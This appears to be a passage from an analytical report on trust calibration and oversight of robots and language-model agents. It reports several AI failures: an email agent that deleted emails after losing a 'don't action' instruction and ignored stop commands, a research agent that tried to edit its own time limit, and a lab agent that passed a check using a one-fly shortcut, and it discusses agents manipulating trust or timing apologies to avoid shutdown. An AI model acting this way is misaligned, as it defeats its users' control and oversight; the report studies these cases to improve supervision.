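| It did not expect to | It has to repair trust afterwards | It needs to do nothing |

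Novel conditions tend to put the agent in the bottom left cell, because its predictions come from conditions it knows. Most of its repairs will therefore follow failures that it didn't foresee and often can't explain. None of the ten propositions that the theory offers for testing addresses this problem.

### When a failure reveals a real limit

Repair is worthwhile when a failure lowers trust more than it should. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people move boxes with a simulated robot in two games. For half of them, the robot failed during the second game. The failure made people trust and like the robot less. It also made them less trustworthy partners, which the researchers judged partly by whether participants kept cooperating.

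Some of that withdrawal may have been sensible. The heavy boxes needed two carriers, but when time is running out, a person whose robot keeps failing is better off carrying the light boxes alone. Persuading that person to cooperate again would help only if the robot had stopped failing.

If a failure revealed a real limit, repair restores trust that the agent doesn't deserve. In the earlier invented example, only one case in twenty was novel, but those cases produced about half of the agent's failures. If that agent promised to do better after every failure, it would be hiding a real limit about half the time.

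A general warning is no better, because people would also stop relying on the agent in routine cases, where it outperforms them. After a failure in fog, the agent should lower the crew's trust in its work in fog and raise their trust in its work in clear weather. It could tell them that fog hid the obstacle, that they should check its work in fog, and that its performance in clear weather hasn't changed. Until someone knows that fog was the cause, the agent should say that the cause is unknown and that the crew should check its work more often. It should try to restore trust fully only after developers have fixed the fault and tested the fix in the condition where the agent failed.

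### What apologies and promises did to trust

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) tested apologies from a robot teammate in a task resembling a first-person shooter game. The robot failed to detect an approaching enemy and then apologised. The researchers varied whether the apology included an explanation, an expression of regret or both. Regret helped to rebuild trust, and it helped more when the robot also explained what had happened.

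The explanation in an apology can help the player predict when the robot is likely to miss an enemy again, but the expression of regret can't. If regret raises trust, the player has no more reason to trust the robot than before. A reassured player may also stop watching for enemies, which is fine if the miss was a fluke but dangerous if the robot can't see well in that terrain. Higher trust after an apology therefore doesn't show that people now rely on the robot appropriately.

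In a study by Esterwood and Robert, how well trust repair worked also depended on people's attitudes towards robots. They assigned each of 100 people to one of four repair strategies, including apologies, denials and explanations, and had a robot violate their trust three times. Repeated failures are a hard test for any verbal strategy, because a third promise to improve is evidence that the first two meant little.

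Studies of trust repair have produced inconsistent results, which *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) aims to explain. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite a review in which explanations worked less well after severe violations and promises had no consistent effect of their own. They conclude that no repair method has proved superior.

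An agent gives up nothing by offering only words, so *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, tested whether giving up some authority would do more to repair trust. Each of 30 participants led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two robots. HelperBot followed orders, while RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the participant before using HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot broke this rule by ordering HelperBot to assist it.

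RescueBot then promised to do better. For one of the two groups, it also began recommending the removal of some stones, instead of announcing that it would remove them, and left the decision to the participant. Participants in this group also got a button to allow or forbid cooperation between the robots.

Participants rated their trust after two minutes, straight after the violation, and at the end. Trust changed significantly over time (p < .01), but the two groups did not differ significantly. On average, trust fell further after the repair.

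The experiment can't show that the promise failed, because every participant received one and trust might have fallen faster without it. Participants also gave the last rating up to 25 minutes after the previous one, so it reflects everything else that happened in the mission, including any irritation with the controls. With 30 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of giving up authority.

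RescueBot's failure also differed from the missed enemy. It had made a decision that belonged to the leader, which didn't show that it was bad at rescuing people. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) studies this distinction. When an agent oversteps by choice, taking away its permission to make that kind of decision can solve the problem whether or not trust recovers. A leader who can veto the robot's plans doesn't need to trust it as much, so a trust rating may be the wrong test of what RescueBot offered.

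Kroon also measured behaviour, as the share of requests for HelperBot that the participant granted, divided by the length of the mission phase. Dividing by length is a mistake, because a participant who grants eight out of ten requests scores 0.2 in a four-minute phase but 0.04 in a 20-minute phase, despite being equally willing in both. Even the undivided share would not show whether sending HelperBot was a good idea. Drone crews' calibration training raised the same problem, since it kept trust in the pilot higher without helping crews overcome more of its failures.

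### Cues based on people's own choices

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) describes a system that tracks whether a person uses the agent or does the task by hand, instead of relying on trust ratings. The system detects overreliance when the person uses the agent when they would be more likely to succeed by hand, and underreliance in the reverse case.

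In the experiment, the system checked only for overreliance. It showed a cue when a person overrelied on the agent and had also done so in at least one of their previous two choices, so a single instance did not trigger a cue.

Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each one, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's current reliability throughout.

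The researchers recruited 194 people online and analysed the 116 who completed at least 15 checkpoints. Most of the others had steered the drone off the route. One group received no cues, and each of the other four received a different kind:

| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
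| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People without cues barely changed their behaviour, although they could hear the thunder and see the reliability indicator fall. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand during the storm than before it. During the storm, however, only the group shown a written message inspected significantly more by hand than the group without cues. The message read "This choice might not be a good idea", which identifies what to reconsider, while a red triangle is only a general warning to be careful.

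People who saw the written message also became significantly better at telling damaged road from undamaged road (p = .04), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .18), which may be due to the small sample. Participants were right about 86% of the time when they inspected by hand in the storm, and the drone was right 50% of the time. Weighting these rates by how often people chose each option gives an expected accuracy of 58% without cues and 73% with the written message. The actual figures were 60% and 72%, so the gain in accuracy was about what the change in choices would predict.

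This is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a rise in trust would be, because the cue moved people towards the option more likely to be right. It doesn't show that they understood why, since some may simply have obeyed the message. People also still used the drone for 37% of inspections in the storm.

Time pressure may also explain some of the apparent overreliance. The researchers asked participants to inspect 22 checkpoints in 510 seconds. They estimated that reaching a checkpoint took 10 seconds and inspecting it by hand took another 15, so doing all 22 by hand would have taken 550 seconds. Automatic inspection was five seconds faster per checkpoint. A participant who used it might have thought it no more accurate than chance and just wanted to finish. Okamura and Yamada recognise that people rely on automation for reasons other than accuracy, and suggest weighting the rule to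 allow for those reasons.

### When the system doesn't know its own reliability

The rule requires an estimate of the agent's current reliability. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers set the reliability themselves and made sure people would do better than the drone in the storm. Okamura and Yamada suggest that a real system could calculate the agent's reliability from models of its sensors and software, and measure people's ability in practice runs. Both methods depend on someone having modelled or tried the relevant conditions beforehand.

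Suppose the drone meets a kind of haze its designers never considered, and its true accuracy falls to 50% while the system still estimates 90%. The system will not detect overreliance, so people who keep using the drone receive no cue. The result is worse if the designers have also switched on the rule for underreliance. A participant who notices the haze and starts inspecting by hand then appears to trust the drone too little, and the system prompts them to go back to it even though they have understood the situation correctly.

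Designers could limit this harm by combining the rule with a check for unfamiliar conditions, such as the surprise index that Conlon and colleagues use. When the index shows that the drone's observations no longer match its predictions, the system should stop encouraging people to rely on the drone, even if its reliability estimate is high. It could still encourage them to check the drone's work.

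The method is also better suited to tasks with many small decisions, such as inspecting potholes with a drone, where a mistake at one checkpoint leaves time to do better at the next. A system that waits for a second instance of overreliance would have acted too late to help the driver on Volvo's test track, who made only one decision.

### Enough trust for the task

In the Delft experiment, a robot gave up authority, which was meant to restore trust. Webb and Hunt treat giving people more control as useful in itself. They argue that a team should aim for enough trust for the task at hand, which they call "satisficing" trust, and that the amount needed changes during a mission. An unreliable drone flying near civilians requires far more trust than a slow rover mapping an empty building.

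The team can raise trust when it is too low, or dampen it when the agent's abilities no longer suit the task. It can also reduce how much trust is needed by giving a person more control, for example by switching the drone from autonomous flight to remote control. This last option is the proposal's most useful contribution because it works even when the agent has a limitation that an apology can't fix.

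Before a mission, the team would agree which tasks the robot may do alone and what would trigger a change. During the mission, software would estimate people's trust from signs such as how often they override the robot, how close they stand to it or where they look. Afterwards, the team would use the logs to simulate what would have happened if it had responded differently.

Webb and Hunt present this as a framework, and most of it is still untested. In one of their experiments, 22 people each worked with two rovers. When the researchers deliberately interrupted communications, one participant said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the rover they used most, but a person may also move out of step with a robot because they are busy or the floor is cluttered.

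The proposal would be safer if it always distinguished the trust a task requires from the trust an agent deserves. A task can demand a lot of trust from an agent that doesn't merit it. The following invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how the right response depends on both:

| Trust required | Trust people have | Trust the agent deserves | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 90 | Raise trust, with evidence |
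| 80 | 60 | 60 | Give a person more control |
| 80 | 90 | 60 | Lower trust and give a person more control |
| 50 | 60 | 90 | Leave it alone |

Software that tracks only people's trust and the mission's needs can't distinguish the first two rows. In both, trust is 20 points too low, but raising it in the second row would lead people to depend on an agent that can't do the task well enough. The last row shows what the idea of sufficient trust adds to calibration. People trust this agent less than it deserves but enough for the job, so there is no need to interrupt them with reassurance.

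### Whether an agent that manages trust can manipulate it

An agent that can detect when its user's trust is falling, and can raise it, could also manipulate that user. De Visser and colleagues list apologies and explanations as repair methods, but also blaming somebody else, playing down an error and "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. They do not necessarily recommend every method they list. But all of these could raise trust, and tuning a system to raise trust does not favor the honest ones.

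The theory assumes that teammates are sincere and benevolent. That may be reasonable for a rescue team's own robots, but it is less so for a product whose maker earns more when people use it more.

Trust repair can do harm even when it is well intended. Webb and Hunt suggest that a robot could start repairing trust when people delegate less to it, monitor it more closely or override it more often. But a competent supervisor also does these things when a robot is going wrong. A robot in a novel condition might fail without noticing, see that its supervisor has begun to check its work, and respond by reassuring the supervisor. That reassurance would weaken the supervisor's checking, the best remaining safeguard, just when the team needs it. When people monitor the robot more closely, it should first look for a fault in itself.

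People have less reason to expect change from a scripted promise than from a colleague's promise. A colleague who breaks a promise usually loses reputation and knows that in advance, while a scripted promise puts no such pressure on the software. This difference weakens the defenders' reply that human colleagues manage each other's trust all the time and that nobody calls a sincere apology manipulative.

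Saying nothing also affects trust. Okamura and Yamada's participants kept using a drone whose answers were no better than guesses until a message prompted them to reconsider, so a designer who doesn't intervene may leave people with a false belief. This is a good argument for warnings but a weaker one for reassurance, particularly expressions of regret, which can change how people feel about the agent without telling them anything about its reliability. Expressing regret may still be harmless, or even helpful, when it keeps people from abandoning a useful agent over a fluke.

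Webb and Hunt's framework also includes some safeguards. People keep control of the mission's goals and can take over from the robot, written rules define who is responsible for what, and logs let others examine how the robot tried to influence its team. These safeguards depend on having commanders and a debriefing. Somebody using an agent alone at home has neither, and may never learn that the agent timed its apologies to avoid being switched off.

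If designers choose the agent's messages after a failure by trust ratings or by how much people use the agent, denials and well-timed expressions of regret will often look like improvements. A message that hides a real limit will count as a failure if designers instead measure whether people accept the agent's good work and catch its mistakes, separately for familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

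## Software agents that act for their users

An agent built on a large language model takes on almost any task its user can describe, from sorting email to writing software. Automated cars, drone pilots and decision aids each do one kind of work, so their designers can at least list the conditions they tested. For a language-model agent, each new task may be a novel condition, and the user may not notice, because typing a request feels much the same every time.

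### What the user hands over

The user gives the agent a goal, such as tidying an inbox, and permissions, such as access to the email account. The agent chooses the means, including which emails to open and what counts as clutter. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe leaving these choices to the agent as delegating discretion.

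Inside the agent, a language model interprets the goal and breaks it into a plan. Other software, which Passi and Singh call the action layer, lets the model open files, run code or send messages to carry out the plan. Either step can lead to a result the user didn't want. Passi and Singh's example is the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit in testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Extending the limit would have let the experiments finish, but the researchers had set it on purpose.

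A user can restrict an agent with an instruction or with a permission. An instruction such as "ask me first" works only while it is in the model's context and the model follows it. A permission that other software enforces, such as read-only access to an email account, holds whatever the model does. Software also enforced The AI Scientist's time limit, but the agent had access to the code that imposed it.

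### An email agent that lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that she ran on her Mac mini and messaged from her phone. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

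The agent began deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its "keep list". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down its processes.

Yue had first tried the agent on a smaller "toy" inbox, and wrote that the same request had been working well there. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that this trial lasted for weeks, and a later article in Fortune (2026) also describes it. In a follow-up post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said that the trial's success had made her overconfident.

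Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes a later message in which the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. The second version fits the command in the user's screenshots better, since that command spared recent emails and those on the list.

### How a large inbox can remove an instruction

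Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction, an agent's working record contains the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions. When the record outgrows the window, the agent replaces it with a shorter version. The model no longer receives anything the shorter version leaves out.

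Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can hold 150,000 words and that each email, with the agent's notes on it, takes 300. A trial inbox of 100 emails uses 30,000 words, which fit without compaction, so the trial could run for months without testing it. An inbox of 10,000 emails needs three million words, so the agent has to compact about 20 times. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the instruction has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of surviving all 20.

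The calculation treats each compaction as independent. This may be too pessimistic, because an instruction that has survived once might be prominent in the summary and so more likely to survive again. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that agents on one programming benchmark lost more rules as compactions accumulated.

The same paper helps explain why the loss is hard to see. For models with very large context windows, forcing compaction earlier barely changed their task scores. But in records of real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore lose the user's conditions and still do its task well. Yue's agent still had a cut-off date and a list of emails to keep, and its work would have looked orderly to anyone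 who didn't know it was supposed to ask first.

### How far the evidence supports Yue's explanation

The news reports are based on Yue's posts and screenshots, so they don't independently confirm the cause. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out yet.

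A later experiment shows that her explanation is at least possible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which her case prompted, asked an agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent complied at first, but after compaction, when the user asked it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Compaction less easily explains why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. The agent may not have read incoming messages until it had finished a series of commands, but this is a guess. If the guess is right, keeping the original instruction would have prevented the deletions, and a working stop button would have limited them.

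When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just put the instruction back in the model's context. A model can easily answer "Yes, I remember" to such a question, whatever its context contained an hour earlier. The summary the agent was working from would be much better evidence.

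The agent also apologised, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and said it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval before acting. The apology is no reason to trust the agent more, but the saved rule might be if the agent reloads it after every compaction. Even then, the rule would only instruct the agent to get approval, without restricting its permissions.

Yue was sensible to try the agent on unimportant email first, and many users wouldn't bother. But her real inbox was larger, and the difference in size turned out to matter. A copy of that inbox would have been a better test. It would have been better still to let the agent read her email but not delete any, since she only wanted suggestions.

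### What happens as people gain experience with an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people usually supervise agents. It draws on millions of interactions, some with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others with agents that customers built on its models. In Claude Code, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

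| Measure | Newer users or simpler tasks | More experienced users or harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Clarifying questions from Claude Code | Fewest on the simplest tasks | More than twice as many on the most complex |
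| Actions by customers' agents with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models weren't the only cause and that growing trust may have been another.

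Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. This caution is important because an agent that asked a question for every 50 lines of code, however certain it was, would also ask more on bigger tasks. Only 13% of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

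Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions. Claude itself classified the actions, and in Anthropic's checks it tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 87% and 67% in the table are upper limits.

### Overreliance or a change in how people supervise

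Users who approve everything automatically may have stopped paying attention. They may also have found that approving each step is a poor use of time, and now watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation because experienced users both use automatic approval more and interrupt more.

The rise in interruptions is decent evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped supervising the agent, but weaker evidence that they catch the mistakes that matter. Users made only about a third of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If automatic approval made their turns twice as long, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute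 of work. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

To see what the figures leave out, suppose three users each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns. Fifty turns contain a serious mistake, 40 in familiar work and 10 in unfamiliar work.

| User | Turns interrupted | Mistakes caught in familiar work | Mistakes caught in unfamiliar work |
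|---|---|---|---|
| Watches closely everywhere | 90 | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Knows the usual mistakes | 90 | 38 of 40 | 2 of 10 |
| Interrupts at random | 90 | 4 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

All three users interrupt the agent as often as Anthropic's experienced users do. The first two also catch the same number of mistakes overall, but the second has learned to supervise the agent only in familiar conditions. Telling these users apart requires a record of which turns contained mistakes and whether the work was familiar to the user.

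Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several measures an organisation could use. It could check whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, whether they disagree with the agent less often as its work gets more complex, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. It could also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many of those errors people catch.

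Planted errors are the most informative of these, because a falling review time could also mean that the reviewer has become faster or the agent better. But a planted error must do no damage if nobody notices it, and people may start looking for the planted kind. Errors that a designer thought of may also differ from those a novel condition produces. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

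### What supervising an agent involved in a biology laboratory

Usage data cover many people but can't show what good supervision looks like. To study this, Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists testing agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary laboratory work. The team set repeatable tasks, ran the agents without watching them continuously, and examined the outputs and logs afterward.

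In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to average the speed of each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had reached its result.

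The agent's shortcut of measuring one fly instead of all ten would fail on other data. If the ten flies average 12 millimetres per second and the chosen fly moves at 12.4, nobody looking at the answer would object. If the next video has the same average but the chosen fly moves at 18, the answer is 50% too high. The agent would have used the same bad method both times, and its first success would have given people a reason to trust it with the second video.

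Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, used a simple plot to check the analysis while it could still be corrected. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't, something is wrong. He also liked to separate the two states with a cut-off in leg speed, because he could see its effect on the screen.

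Some errors don't show in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the legs still alternate in the plot, but each label describes the wrong moment. Testing the code on a short file with known answers would catch this better than looking at the plot more carefully.

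The team also argued about how much to tell the agent beforehand. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' planning. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. For an ordinary user, who wants the work done properly and isn't testing the agent, including the extra detail is a good idea unless writing it takes longer than doing the job.

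### What Passi and Singh recommend

Passi and Singh group this work into steering the agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing it afterwards. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the agent, can see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it. They think designers mostly add buttons for intervening and neglect the first two conditions, because a confirmation box is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done.

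A full log of what software agents did doesn't give their user a usable account of it. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading the log would take about half an hour, and most people could answer the question themselves in that time.

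Passi and Singh want builders of agents to show users the few signs that matter for the task, explain what each control does, and let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it. They want organisations that use agents to secure the right to inspect records after an incident, decide in advance who may halt an agent, and give those people time and training. Teams would need ways to review and escalate problems, so that supervision doesn't depend on one user.

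The click-through link should lead to what the agent did, such as the list of flies it averaged, and not only to its explanation. Passi and Singh themselves warn that an agent's explanation of its own work can be incomplete or wrong.

The fieldwork is good evidence about the kinds of mistakes agents make and the effort it takes to find them, but it covers only one laboratory and can't show how common the mistakes are. The team's job was to find faults in agents, so they probably looked harder than most users would. Passi and Singh did not test their recommendations, but the one about authority and time seems hard to dispute, since somebody who has ten minutes to approve a day's work can't do much with a better log.

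### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues go further in a position paper published in August 2026, arguing that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision needs. This is Bainbridge's argument about process plants, applied to agents that ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. Passi co-wrote both this paper and the laboratory report, so the two aren't independent.

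The paper's newest idea is a feedback loop. A tired person approves a plan after skimming it. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it in training, so the next version of the agent produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. People then read even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, wherever developers want well-checked work but measure approval.

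The loop is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in a deployed agent. Some of the evidence that skills decline comes from older research on automation, and some comes from people's descriptions of their own boredom. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with help isn't the same as supervising an agent, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

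Anthropic gave a more favourable account of similar behaviour in a report six months earlier. It argued that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues would partly agree, since they also propose letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. They disagree mainly about whether people left to monitor an agent will stay good at it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that they will, though its data do show people intervening more.

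Users may learn an agent's habits over several months but lose their own skills over several years. Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a report by Anthropic, so lost practice is a reasonable worry. Researchers could test for it by planting errors in the same people's work every few months and comparing those who regularly do the task by hand with those who don't.

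Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. The second is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read them closely and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too long. The third is that better-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. They doubt this because the people whose ratings train those agents may prefer fluent answers to correct ones.

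Proposed remedies for overreliance include asking people to write down their own view before they see the agent's, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly practice the task without AI. The last is close to the hands-on control that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. People may resist these remedies, since early evidence suggests that users like systems less when they reduce overreliance.

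### Comparing the safeguards

The email and fruit fly cases are useful for comparing safeguards because one agent acted without permission and the other reached an acceptable answer by a bad method.

| Safeguard | Yue's email | The fruit flies |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the plan first | Little help, because the agent departed from the agreement later | Helps if the plan states how to average |
| Clarifying questions | Little help if the agent has lost the instruction and has nothing to be unsure about | Helps only if the agent treats the method as an open question |
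| Limits on irreversible actions | Prevents the deletions | No help, because nothing irreversible happened |
| Summary of assumptions | Helps if the agent lists its current rules after each compaction | Helps if the agent reports that one fly stands for all |
| Automatic failure detection | Helps if it can halt a mass deletion | A check on the answer fails, but a check that every fly was included works |

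Reviewing a plan is probably the most familiar of these, and researchers have begun to test it with users. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied users' involvement in planning and in execution separately. Some participants could edit, add, delete or split the steps of an agent's plan, while others had to accept it. Within each group, only some could correct the results of each step. The study concluded that agents can work well when the plan is good and users step in during execution where necessary, but that a plausible plan easily misleads people about how far to trust the agent.

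In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), 30 people earned bonuses for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Explanations from the language model made people better at judging plans but didn't change their trust much. Letting the model refine its plan seemed to raise trust without significantly improving people's judgment. The study is small and preliminary, but the second result resembles the finding that apologies raised trust in robots without telling people anything useful.

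Even a correct plan does not guarantee what an agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. But Yue's agent had followed the same agreement for weeks, and no review at the start would have revealed that the agreement would disappear halfway through.

Clarifying questions take less reading than a plan does, but each one interrupts the user. Suppose answering a question takes one minute. If a wrong guess takes two minutes to fix, the agent should ask only when it is more likely than not to guess wrong. If a wrong guess means ten hours of restoring deleted files, it should ask when the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 600. A sensible agent would therefore ask few questions about the wording of a draft and many about deletions. To do this, it needs a reasonably accurate estimate of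 its chance of being wrong, but language models' confidence is not always a good guide on unfamiliar questions.

Limits on irreversible actions are the best protection against a lost instruction because they don't depend on such an estimate. They can still fail if the user approves every request without reading it, and they don't prevent unnoticed mistakes in method. Designers also have to decide what counts as irreversible. A user can easily restore one email from the trash, but finding the important ones among hundreds is hard.

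A summary of assumptions could cover both cases, provided it is short and the agent reports honestly. For compaction, *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting the user's standing conditions from the conversation and storing them separately from the summary. That seems more promising than keeping a full copy of the conversation on disk, because an agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search the copy for it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no method, including the full copy, that consistently beat the ordinary summary.

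Automatic detection can run constantly without tiring anyone, but frequent false alarms would make people ignore it. It works best on properties that someone can state precisely, such as "no more than ten deletions without approval" or "every fly appears in the average". Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing the agent's summary of its work with the raw log, which would catch false claims that everything went to plan.

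### What developers' own rules ask of an uncertain model

Model developers also write guidance for when a model isn't sure what its user wants. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intention is unclear, the model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. Agents should be more cautious, to limit irreversible harm from misunderstandings.

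Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, states that the model should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and should seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply would slow the work, it recommends finding a way to ask while continuing to work, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It advises that stopping to check is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous.

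Both documents set sensible priorities that match the arithmetic of the one-minute question. But the rules state the developers' aims, and only tests can show how often a model follows them. Rules that apply only when the model is unsure are also of little use after compaction, because a model that has lost the instruction to wait may treat the task as an ordinary request to clean up an inbox. A rule to confirm before any mass deletion would still apply, since the model only needs to recognise that it is about to delete many items.
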